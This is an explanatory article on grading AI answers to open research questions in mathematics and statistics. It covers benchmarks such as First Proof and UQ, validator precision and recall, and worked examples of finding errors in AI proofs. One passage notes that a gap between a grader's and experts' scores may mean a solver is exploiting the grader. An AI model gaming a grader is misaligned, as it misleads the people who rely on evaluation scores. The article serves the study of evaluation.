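# Grading AI answers to open research questions: how experts reach verdicts and how far the verdicts can be trusted

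## Why answers without an answer key need expert judges

AI models now produce answers to research questions in mathematics and statistics that have no published solution. There is no answer key to check them against, as there is for an exam, so someone who knows the field has to read each argument and decide whether it holds. Companies, universities and evaluation groups then count those decisions and publish the totals as measures of what a model can do.

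A case from February 2026 shows what the reading involves. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and shared its proofs on February 14, a day after the solutions came out. Question 2, from representation theory, is roughly whether a single function can do a certain job for every member of an infinite family of representations. OpenAI at first thought its proof was likely correct, but by February 20 it had concluded, based on the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, that the proof was wrong (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

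Paul Nelson, who posed the question, had already seen attempts at it fail in his trials with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro (a public model, not the one OpenAI used). Some attempts built a new function for each representation, which solves a much easier problem with a well-known answer. The best attempt chose a suitable function and correctly reduced the question to showing that one particular integral is not zero, but then relied on a "standard" existence result with a condition that never holds. A reader from outside the field would have no particular reason to question that step, because the reductions before it are sound and the result is presented as standard. Scientific American described most of the First Proof submissions as "very convincing nonsense". The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math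 problems test AI*.

An *open research question* is one that has no published answer when a model attempts it. The model's answer is a *candidate answer* until somebody confirms or refutes it. A *verdict* is a judge's recorded decision on that answer, such as correct, incorrect or needs major revisions. The *question author* is the person who posed the question, such as Nelson; question-and-answer websites call this person the original poster. A *referee* is a specialist who did not pose the question but agrees to judge an answer, much like a peer reviewer for a journal.

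### What a judge can compare an answer with

A question can lack a published answer because nobody has solved it, because whoever solved it has not published yet, or because someone posted the question online and nobody replied. The judge has different material to work with in each case.

When nobody has solved a question, the judge has its wording, the accepted theorems of the field and the candidate answer to work from. Often nobody knows even whether the true answer is yes or no. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), avoids part of this difficulty through its choice of problems. Epoch AI considers research papers in ordinary mathematical prose laborious to evaluate and "error-prone even for humans", so it looks for problems whose solutions a fairly simple program can check, such as some requests for an explicit object with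 stated properties. Even then, a mathematician has to confirm a solution before it counts in the headline chart, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, for a problem that Epoch AI rated "moderately interesting".

When the question author already has a solution, the judge can compare the candidate answer with it, but a correct answer may look different. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that correct answers are not always unique, because a true statement may have several proofs and a false one several counterexamples. A judge who required a match would have failed the answers to two of the questions. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, found that the best model answer was correct and needed less computation than her own. Joe Kileel, who set question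 9, got an answer that used the same algebraic relations as his but proved their properties by another route.

The private solution does show which conclusion is correct. Some models concluded that no relations of the required kind exist, and Kileel could reject those answers quickly. But a correct conclusion is weak evidence of a correct proof, since a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Having solved the problem probably helps the question author more by showing where the difficulty is, so they can check that part of the argument first.

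Posted questions that nobody has answered are the least certain of all, because we can only guess whether they are unsolved. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 of them from the Stack Exchange websites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology. Each question had to be at least two years old and have no replies, which makes it more likely that the question is unsolved but doesn't guarantee it. The judge can consult the original post, any comments under it and, if still around, the poster, who can explain what the question meant. The judge also has to search the literature, since a solution may exist somewhere the poster never looked.

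The same doubt applies to more prestigious lists. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, called this a misrepresentation. He said that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a paper with a solution (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*). So a judge may have to decide both whether an answer is right and whether it is new.

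### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a right one (a *false negative*). Suppose a model gives 100 candidate answers, of which 10 are right. A judge accepts 12 answers, and 8 of them are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rejected | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The *base rate* is the share of all candidate answers that are right, here 10%. The judge has made 4 false positives and 2 false negatives, so 94 of the 100 verdicts are correct, only 4 more than the 90 a judge would get by rejecting every answer without reading it.

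Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends heavily on how many of the answers being judged are right. Suppose the same judge, who accepts 80% of right answers and about 4.4% of wrong ones (4 out of 90), grades 100 answers. If 50 of them are right, precision is about 95%, but if only one is right, it drops to about 15%. Hard open questions tend to put judges closer to the second case, because models get few of them right, so a precision figure from an easier set of questions will not carry over.

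Nobody can fill in this table for a real open question, because that requires already knowing which answers are good. Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because additional specialists can read the 12 accepted answers. Estimating recall requires searching the 88 rejected answers for two good ones, which few specialists have a reason to do.

### Refuting takes one error, confirming takes every step

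A single error anywhere in a proof is enough to invalidate it, and the error can be very short. In question 7 of First Proof, Shmuel Weinberger asked whether certain groups can arise from a particular kind of compact space. The model proofs used a lemma connecting the fixed points of a map with a quantity called its Lefschetz number. Weinberger refuted the lemma with the example of shifting the whole number line by a fixed distance. No point stays where it was, so the number should be zero, but the model's definition gives −1. This example takes a minute to check, and it invalidates the pages of argument that depend on the lemma.

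Finding a false lemma in a proof doesn't rule out another argument for the same conclusion. Weinberger could rule out every proof that relied only on what the AI proofs assumed about the space, because he knew of a published counterexample that satisfies all those assumptions. That kind of refutation takes much more knowledge than finding one bad step.

To confirm a proof, the judge has to check all of it. If a proof has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real steps are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why a proof that looks nearly perfect everywhere can still be more likely wrong than right. The judge also cannot check a random sample of steps and extrapolate, because errors do not fall at random. In a later round of the same project, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First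 Proof Second Batch*, found that AI solutions often treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps.

Mohammed Abouzaid's experience with his own question 8 shows how much work grading can take, even for a judge who knows the answer. He could tell in advance that the best model answers had a gap, because they never addressed whether certain choices made near each corner and each edge of a surface were compatible. Finding the actual error in one of them still took what he called "a careful reading". The error was the assumption that the edges and corners can be surrounded by regions that do not overlap, although every edge runs into a corner.

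A candidate answer can be easy to check when it is itself a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional map that violates the conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable and short enough to fit into one social media post. A checker has to compute the determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirm that several different inputs give the same output, which means no inverse can exist. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* attributes the ease of verification to the map's brevity. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, checks the map in the proof-checking program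 Isabelle.

One counterexample can therefore overturn a conjecture that had stood for 87 years, and a competent reader can confirm it in an afternoon. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover every polynomial map, and a referee would have had to follow the entire argument. When an evaluation includes both kinds of answer, its verdicts on counterexamples are more secure than its verdicts on proofs.

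### Why evaluators moved to open questions

Exams avoid most of these problems and were the usual way to test models until about 2025, but they stopped distinguishing strong models from one another. Nie and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, for which specialists wrote the hardest questions they could think of. The best score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. Nie and colleagues also argue that exam writers who aim for difficulty move away from questions people want answered, whereas an unsolved question is usually hard and somebody wants the answer.

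Mathematicians also objected that models search the literature so well that a correct answer to a published problem may show only that the model found the solution there. Using problems with unpublished solutions removes most, if not all, of that possibility. Contest problems, the other common test material, have little to do with the research mathematicians do. OpenAI gave a similar reason for entering First Proof, saying that benchmarks can fail to test long chains of reasoning and the choice of the right abstraction.

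By 2026 there was also a practical reason to use expert judges, because models had begun to answer open questions. On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the announcement as a shock to the mathematical world. Epoch AI launched its open-problems benchmark in July. In September it added another, with 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

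The most famous result so far came on November 20, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that a paper on such a problem would normally face months or years of expert review. Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and reviewers went through its 17 million lines within a day.

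Most AI results do not come with a complete machine-checked proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in October, and only 42% had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days. Someone has to check the rest by reading the mathematics, and a mistake in that reading would affect more than a benchmark score, because other researchers will want to build on these theorems.

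Researchers who use AI to prove their own theorems face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026), a probability theory paper, determines how quickly a certain sequence of random rotations becomes thoroughly mixed. Its author spent about three days finding and assembling the proof with OpenAI's Codex, and about another day repairing it. The AI agents tried to refute one another's intermediate claims, and counterexamples disproved several that were too strong. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. The paper still treats agreement among AI agents only as a reason to check further, and it states that the AI audits do not replace a human audit.

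## Screening answers with AI before an expert sees them

Models produce answers much faster than specialists can read them, so evaluators often have an AI procedure read the answers first and send people only the ones it accepts. Nie and colleagues call such a procedure a *validator* when it works without an answer key. They avoid "judge" and "verifier" because the procedure mainly rules out wrong answers and can't establish that an answer is right. Their UQ project, from August 2025, is a useful example because they published the procedure and a test of its mistakes, although the models it used are now more than a year old.

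### From three million questions to 500

UQ starts with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and uses simple rules to remove about 99% of them, leaving 33,916. A question must be old, have no replies, and rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also needs a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and net upvotes (5 to 75). The rules also drop questions with images and questions with "why" in the title, which tend to be open-ended.

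Language models then filter the questions. GPT-4o attempts each one, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, assesses the question and the attempt. A question stays in only if o4-mini estimates GPT-4o's chance of being right at 40% or less and an expert's chance of solving the question at 70% or less. In each of three separate calls, o4-mini must also rate the question as well defined, solvable in principle and objective. The filter leaves 7,685 questions. Technology questions fall from 26.5% of the pool to 2%, while science, which includes mathematics, rises from 63% to 80%.

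People choose the final 500 questions, though for the large sites they rely mostly on votes. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, supplies its 200 top-voted remaining questions, and the more general Mathematics site supplies 108. Cross Validated, the statistics site, supplies only 9. UQ results are therefore mostly about mathematics, and nine questions are too few to support any conclusion about statistics. The filtering also removes questions that a model seems able to answer, which lowers the base rate of correct answers and makes validation harder.

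### Three checks, three runs each

The validator applies three checks in order:

1. A model infers from the answer what the question must have been, and compares this with the real question. An answer that drifted to a different problem should fail here.
2. A model looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. A model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each check runs three times, and an answer must pass all three runs to move on, so it is rejected if it fails any one of the nine runs. The main version uses OpenAI's o3 throughout.

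Testing a validator requires questions with known answers. Nie and colleagues used 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, had five models answer 100 each, and kept the reference answers hidden from the validator. Only about 65 of the 500 answers were right, a base rate of 13%. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Validator (2025) | Accepted | Right among accepted | Right but rejected | Precision | Recall |
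| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 445 | 59 | 6 | 13% | 91% |
| Three checks, o3 | 71 | 22 | 42 | 31% | 34% |
| Three checks, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must both approve | 40 | 16 | 49 | 40% | 25% |

The plain prompt accepted almost everything, so its precision was about the same as picking answers at random. The two-model version did much better, but 60% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it rejected three quarters of the right ones. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, lower than the 87% it would have scored by rejecting all 500 answers.

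Even so, the screen saves work. An expert would find about one right answer in every eight without screening, compared with two in every five after the two-model screen. It is less clear whether these numbers carry over to UQ itself, because exam questions have definite reference answers, whereas many of the MathOverflow questions call for a proof. The same validators showed similar accuracy patterns on Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers, but that set had only 30 questions.

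### Why stricter checking did not reliably raise precision

An extra check raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. When the o3 pipeline went from three runs of each check to five, the right answers it accepted fell from 22 to 16 and the wrong ones only from 49 to 45, so precision dropped from 31% to 26%.

Voting rules had the same problem. When o3 ran only the correctness check, five times per answer, a majority vote accepted 143 answers, of which 37 were right. Requiring all five runs to agree cut this to 34 answers, of which 9 were right. The stricter rule discarded about three quarters of the right answers but raised precision only from 25.9% to 26.5%.

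The likely reason is that if o3 misses an error once, it will probably miss it again, while each additional run is another chance to reject a right answer that looks unfamiliar. Suppose each run independently has a 90% chance of approving a certain right answer. All nine runs will then approve it 39% of the time, and all fifteen only 21% of the time. Nie and colleagues also point out that their validators return only a yes or no, with no confidence threshold to adjust, and that there were few right answers to find. Adding a model from another company did raise precision, though 40 accepted answers are too few to say by how much. Precision presumably rose because o3 and Gemini miss somewhat different errors.

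### Bias towards a model's own family

With simple prompts, the validators overestimated how often models were right. Gemini overrated its own answers considerably more than other models' answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated all models' answers. The full o3 pipeline removed most of this bias.

Related models probably share misconceptions, so one can miss a wrong step that another writes. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) saw this in *QED*, a system that writes and checks proofs, when they used the same model for both jobs. The checker often missed subtle flaws, even though it ran in a separate call and could not see the writer's reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 AI proofs with human grades. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4%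 of its own. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of each other model's. Of the four models they compared this way, all but Qwen3 did worse on their own proofs.

This makes validators a poor basis for ranking models. In the UQ test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first under at least one of six validators. At a precision of 31%, more than two thirds of the answers a validator passes are wrong, so the ranking depends heavily on which models' wrong answers it misses. The o3 pipeline did reproduce the true order, but confirming this required an answer key.

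### What the expert receives

The o3 pipeline accepted answers from o3-pro, the best model, on 75 of the 500 UQ questions, and an answer from at least one model on 144. People had checked 91 of the 144 by September 2025 and confirmed ten. o3 had checked each accepted answer nine times without finding a fatal problem. This screening removes most of the obvious errors before an expert sees the answers, but leaves those the model can't detect by reading. In UQ, these were often citations of papers that don't exist, which the validator was poorly equipped to detect because it relied on reasoning models rather than models built for web search.

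Passing the AI screen is still evidence in an answer's favour. But fluent writing and correct routine steps give the expert weaker evidence than usual, because the screen has already selected for them.

Right answers that the validator rejects are also lost, and nobody notices because no human reviews them. On the other 356 questions, no answer passed the screen to reach a human reviewer. In the exam test, the o3 pipeline rejected about two right answers for each one it accepted. If UQ is similar, most of the right answers were among those that nobody judged.

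A larger effort at Google DeepMind shows another kind of error that survives screening. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Its built-in verifier let through 212 answers, and people could give 200 of them a definite grade. Of those, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid arguments about a misread or misstated problem, so checking their logic would not reveal the error. These errors usually arose because a technical term has several accepted meanings and nobody had told Aletheia which one the website uses.

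Feng and colleagues added a second screen, in which mathematicians who were mostly not experts in the relevant field narrowed the pool to 27 candidates, accepting noisier judgments in exchange for speed. They spent the most effort checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Those checks cut their count of new solutions from nine to five.

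The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, and that the 700 were "open" only according to the database's label. The team also did not grade the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some of those may be right.

### How AI graders have improved since

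Later work compares AI grades with human grades on full proofs. The results depend a lot on whether the AI grader has a correct solution to compare the proof with, which a validator for open questions never has.

The main test with a reference solution is IMO-GradingBench, from Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It contains 1,000 AI solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. The team also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores for a range of models correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. A grader can reach correlations this high and still misgrade many individual proofs. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), this grader marked 98 "almost correct" proofs as fully correct. A newer grader,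 developed automatically by an AI system, reduced that to 70. Its overall accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, but the share of fully correct proofs it recognised was 6 points lower. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) adds that a gap between the Gemini grader's scores and experts' scores may mean that a solver is exploiting the grader.

Grading with a reference has also become cheap. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models grade all 1,000 proofs as pass or fail. A majority vote had a precision of 74% and a recall of 91%. Here requiring a unanimous vote did raise precision, to 86%, while recall fell to 78%. About 34% of these proofs deserved a pass, whereas only 13% of the answers in the UQ test were right, and a higher base rate raises precision. At a base rate of 13%, the unanimous vote's error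 rates would still give a precision of about 63%, well above UQ's 40%. Grayzel does not claim that the result carries over to grading without a reference.

The Open Proof Corpus gives some reason for optimism about that harder task. Without a reference solution, GPT-5 judged 89.3% of the corpus's test proofs correctly, and 90.8% with a majority vote of five runs, close to the 90.4% rate at which two human graders agreed. Showing GPT-5 the reference solution made no real difference. However, most of these problems come from high-school competitions, and a strong model may be able to solve many of them itself and so hardly need the reference. Weaker models did badly. GPT-4.1 was right 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have scored by calling every proof wrong.

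More advanced mathematics is harder to grade. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 AI proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They deliberately kept plausible proofs on which a screening model gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set probably resembles what reaches an expert more closely than a random sample would. The table shows how well four models graded the proofs without a reference. The last column shows the calculated precision if the table's rates held at UQ's base rate.

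| Model | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Precision if 13% were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 would match the precision of the 2025 o3 pipeline while keeping more than twice as many right answers, and it needs one run instead of nine. That looks like an improvement, although the two tests use different material. The models still accept between a quarter and three fifths of the wrong proofs. They also sometimes reject a proof for a bad reason. When a rejection counted only if the explanation matched the expert's, GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. An expert who relies on the model's explanation to find the error would often look in the wrong place.

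In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with the human grades on the resulting 48 proofs as well as two experts agreed with each other.

Some newer validators have much higher reported precision, but usually on easier pools of answers. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certified 105 of 185 answers to questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. Its precision was between 84.5% and 95.4% (95% interval). These figures imply that around half of the 185 answers were right, compared with 13% in the UQ test, so much of the improvement over UQ's 40% precision may come from the higher share of right answers.

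The QED result is harder to dismiss because it comes from research projects with no known solution. The AI verifier passed 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts who had contributed the problems accepted all 17. QED checks for the kinds of error that passed screening elsewhere. It compares the claim in the proof with the original question word by word, and it confirms that each cited source exists, contains the quoted statement and applies to the case. The word-by-word comparison would not have helped with the Erdős problems whose wording was wrong. Even with no errors in 17 proofs, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 16%, or higher if several of the proofs address the same project. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right.

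### Protecting the right answers first

UQ's designers put precision first, to spare reviewers. In October 2026 some of the same researchers reversed the priority. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, argue that right answers to hard questions are too rare to lose. They fix the share of right answers that the screen may reject, for example at 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. If *p* is the base rate, *k* the recall and *r* the share of wrong answers rejected, the number of answers an expert has to read for each right one found is

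1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p* × *k*),

which is just one divided by the precision.

Their system, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from confirming them. One component splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists anything suspicious in each. Another takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or fatal, repeating the judgment 16 times. OSVerify rejects the proof if any suspected error gets enough "fatal" votes. The idea is that checking a specific suspected error is easier than searching a whole proof for errors.

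The researchers tested this on labelled solutions to the First Proof problems, using a deliberately weak model. With rejection thresholds set to lose at most 5% of right answers, repeated voting on whole proofs rejected 36% of the wrong ones and OSVerify rejected 58%. If one answer in ten is right, an expert reads 10 answers for each right one found without a screen, about 7 with voting and about 5 with OSVerify. If only one in a hundred is right, the expert still reads about 45 with OSVerify. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they tested on. On new questions, the screen might lose more than 5% of right answers.

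With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human readers and twelve rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed the error.

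## How an expert checks an answer, and where the errors hide

A specialist who receives a candidate answer has little reason to start at the first line and read to the end. Some tests take only minutes, and an answer that fails one of them may need no further reading. A sensible order is:

1. Does the answer address the question asked?
2. Does it survive quick tests, such as special cases, a change of scale or known counterexamples?
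3. Where is the hard step, and what happens there?
4. Do the cited results exist, and do they say what the argument needs?
5. Does each remaining step follow from the ones before it?

In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues published the referee reports for the second batch of First Proof, which are probably the most detailed public record of such checks. Thirty specialists refereed 39 answers from four AI systems to ten problems whose solutions were still unpublished. The reports label each answer by problem and system, so 4C is the answer to problem 4 from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and 4D is the one from Momus, a Princeton system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

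### Wrong questions and quick refutations

Some answers never address the question. Answer 4B, from a UCLA system, proves a different and weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. In an example from Nie and colleagues, someone asked for a fast way to find the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the matrix acts) when their sizes are already known. o4-mini gave four technical reasons why nobody has a fast method, without proving that none exists. The human reviewer called this "a long winded way of saying 'I don't know,'" although the answer had passed every run of the researchers' AI validator.

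If the answer does address the question, the specialist can test its claims on easy cases. Problem 3 of the second batch is about independent coins that each come up heads with probability *p*. The coins have weights that add up to 1. For which *p* is the total weight of the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights?

With three coins of equal weight and *p* = 0.4, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or three coins come up heads, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. That is less than 0.4, so any answer that includes *p* = 0.4 is wrong. A reader who has taken a first course in probability can check this.

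Changing the scale is another quick test, and it was enough to refute the start of 4D. Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, is about maps from one four-dimensional box to another that do not increase any area. Call the sides of the first box R₁ to R₄ and those of the second S₁ to S₄, from shortest to longest. Under certain conditions, the task is to prove that at least one of two inequalities holds for some fixed positive number *k*. One of them is

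R₁R₂R₃R₄ > *k* S₁ S₂^(1/2) S₃^(3/2) S₄.

If both boxes are enlarged by a factor *c*, the map can be enlarged with them and still increases no area, so a true general inequality must still hold. The left side is a product of four lengths, so it grows by a factor of *c*⁴. The exponents on the right, 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1, also add up to 4, so that side grows by the same factor and Guth's inequality passes this check.

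Momus stated two inequalities on its first page whose left sides scale by *c*⁴ and right sides by *c*⁵. Each inequality therefore fails for large enough *c* if the left side is supposed to be larger, or for small enough *c* if it is supposed to be smaller. The referee could reject both without following the strategy of the proof. Another referee noted that Momus seemed to realise it had gone wrong.

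These tests can refute an answer but cannot prove it. An inequality with matching exponents may still be false, and a formula that works for three coins may fail for four.

### A worked example from mathematics

A question from the UQ collection shows how a simple test can find the bad step in a technical proof. It concerns rules that assign a number to every bounded continuous function on a space, much as an average does. Each rule splits into an ordinary part, which is an integral, and a second part that, on a space such as the real line, depends only on how the function behaves at infinity. The poster asked whether the ordinary part changes continuously whenever the whole rule does.

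o3 answered yes. Its first three steps deal with functions of *compact support*, which on the real line means functions that are zero outside some bounded stretch. Step 4 extends the result to every bounded continuous function *f*. o3 multiplies *f* by a cut-off that equals 1 on a large region and falls to 0 outside a slightly larger one. This gives functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, which agree with *f* on larger and larger regions. o3 then states that they converge to *f* *uniformly*, meaning that the largest gap between fₙ and *f*, anywhere in the space, shrinks to zero.

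To test this, let *f* be the constant function 1 on the real line. Each fₙ is 1 on some stretch and 0 far away from it, so for every *n* the gap between fₙ and *f* is 1 somewhere on the line. The largest gap therefore never shrinks, and Step 4 is false even for a constant function.

This mistake is easy to make because the gap at any single point disappears once the region grows large enough to include that point. The convergence holds at each point separately, but not uniformly across all points.

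A specialist could also have been suspicious of Step 4 because it implies too much. If functions of compact support could uniformly approximate every bounded function, the rule's values on them would determine the whole rule. These functions are all zero far out, so Step 4 in effect assumes that the part of the rule that depends on what happens infinitely far out is always zero. The poster's question is interesting only because that part can be nonzero.

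The constant function refutes o3's argument but doesn't show that o3's conclusion is false. The answer still has some value because its first three steps cover a weaker version of the claim that the poster had suggested.

The UQ validator caught this error. All three runs of its check for factual and logical errors rejected the answer, each using the constant function 1 as the counterexample, and a human reviewer approved the reasoning. None of the runs flagged a smaller slip in Step 1, where o3 proves an equality only for radii larger than the width of the region where the function is nonzero, then takes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. The equality is still true, because finitely many balls of any radius can cover such a region. A specialist reading line by line would correct Step 1 in a sentence, but repairing Step 4 would take a new idea.

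### A worked example from statistics

An answer in statistics often recommends a method, and the judge can test what the method does. Suppose someone inspects 20 items from a production line and asks for a 95% confidence interval for the defect rate. A model recommends the standard textbook interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*),

where p̂ is the share of defects in the sample and *n* is the number of items. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. This percentage is the interval's *coverage*.

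A sample with no defects shows the problem. Both p̂ and the square root are 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses a true defect rate of 5%. At that rate, the probability of no defects among 20 independent items is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the coverage is at most about 64%. The interval contains 5% when there are one to four defects and misses it when there are five or more, which makes the exact coverage 63.9%.

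The judge could also find this by simulation. A program that draws 10,000 samples at a defect rate of 5% would estimate the coverage with a standard error of about half a percentage point, precise enough to refute a claim of 95%. But a simulation only tests the cases it includes. At a defect rate of 50%, the same interval with 20 items has a coverage of about 96%, so a judge who tried only that rate would miss the error.

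A derivation can cover every case. The theorem behind the textbook formula is that for any fixed rate strictly between 0 and 1, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. A model could quote this correctly in support of its recommendation, but it doesn't mean that a large sample makes the interval safe. With 1,000 items and a defect rate of 0.1%, the probability of no defects is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the coverage is again no better than about 63%. For every sample size there is some rate at which the interval does this badly. Relying on the theorem to show that a large sample is safe repeats the mistake in o3's Step 4, because the convergence holds for each rate separately but not for all rates at once.

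Neither simulation nor derivation settles which method the person should use instead. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, is guaranteed to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Its coverage in the example is 98.4%, but its intervals tend to be wide. The Wilson interval, another common alternative, tends to have coverage closer to 95% on average across rates, but in this example it covers the true rate only 92.5% of the time. A safety inspector may need the guarantee, while someone comparing hundreds of production lines may prefer the shorter Wilson interval, so two competent statisticians could agree on all of these numbers and still recommend different intervals.

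The judge also has to ask where the data came from, because all of these calculations assume that the 20 items are independent. If the items came off the line in one run and a single fault can spoil several in a row, a simulation that treats them as independent would give a precise result that doesn't apply to them. The judge could not find this error by checking the formula or the code.

Some statistical questions ask for a theorem. The judge then has to check a proof, as in any other part of mathematics, and can also use simulation as a quick test. There is little published evidence on how experts check AI answers in statistics. Only one of the ten answers that reviewers had confirmed in UQ came from the statistics site. First Proof (2026) lists statistics among the fields in its October batch, but that batch had only ten problems.

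### What happens at the hard step

If an answer survives the quick tests, I'd expect the specialist to look next for the place where the problem is difficult.

The First Proof contributors wrote down what was new or difficult in their own solutions before anyone ran the AI systems, which made it easier to identify where the difficulty lay in each problem. When nobody has solved the problem, the specialist has to infer where the difficulty lies from why known methods fail.

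Problem 5 is whether an equation with random disturbances can have more than one *invariant measure*, roughly a statistical pattern that persists once the system is in it. Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University, one of the contributors, had explained that the classical methods fail because one term is too irregular for them. A specialist would therefore first check how an answer handles that term.

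In 5C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a known result at exactly this point but misquoted it. The result holds for *almost every* starting state, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero, but ChatGPT used it as though it held for every one.

A toy example shows why the difference between "almost every" and "every" matters. Imagine a system with two states, A and B, that always stays in the state where it starts. "Always A" is one long-run pattern. Under this pattern, B has probability zero, so the system follows "always A" from almost every starting state. "Always B" is a second pattern, but anyone who replaced "almost every" with "every" would conclude that "always A" is the only one.

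ChatGPT called this property the "key point" in its answer, so it had found the difficulty, but it then misquoted a theorem to get past it. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, supplied the missing step in 5A by proving a new estimate for the irregular term. The rest of the argument is then classical, and all three referees accepted it.

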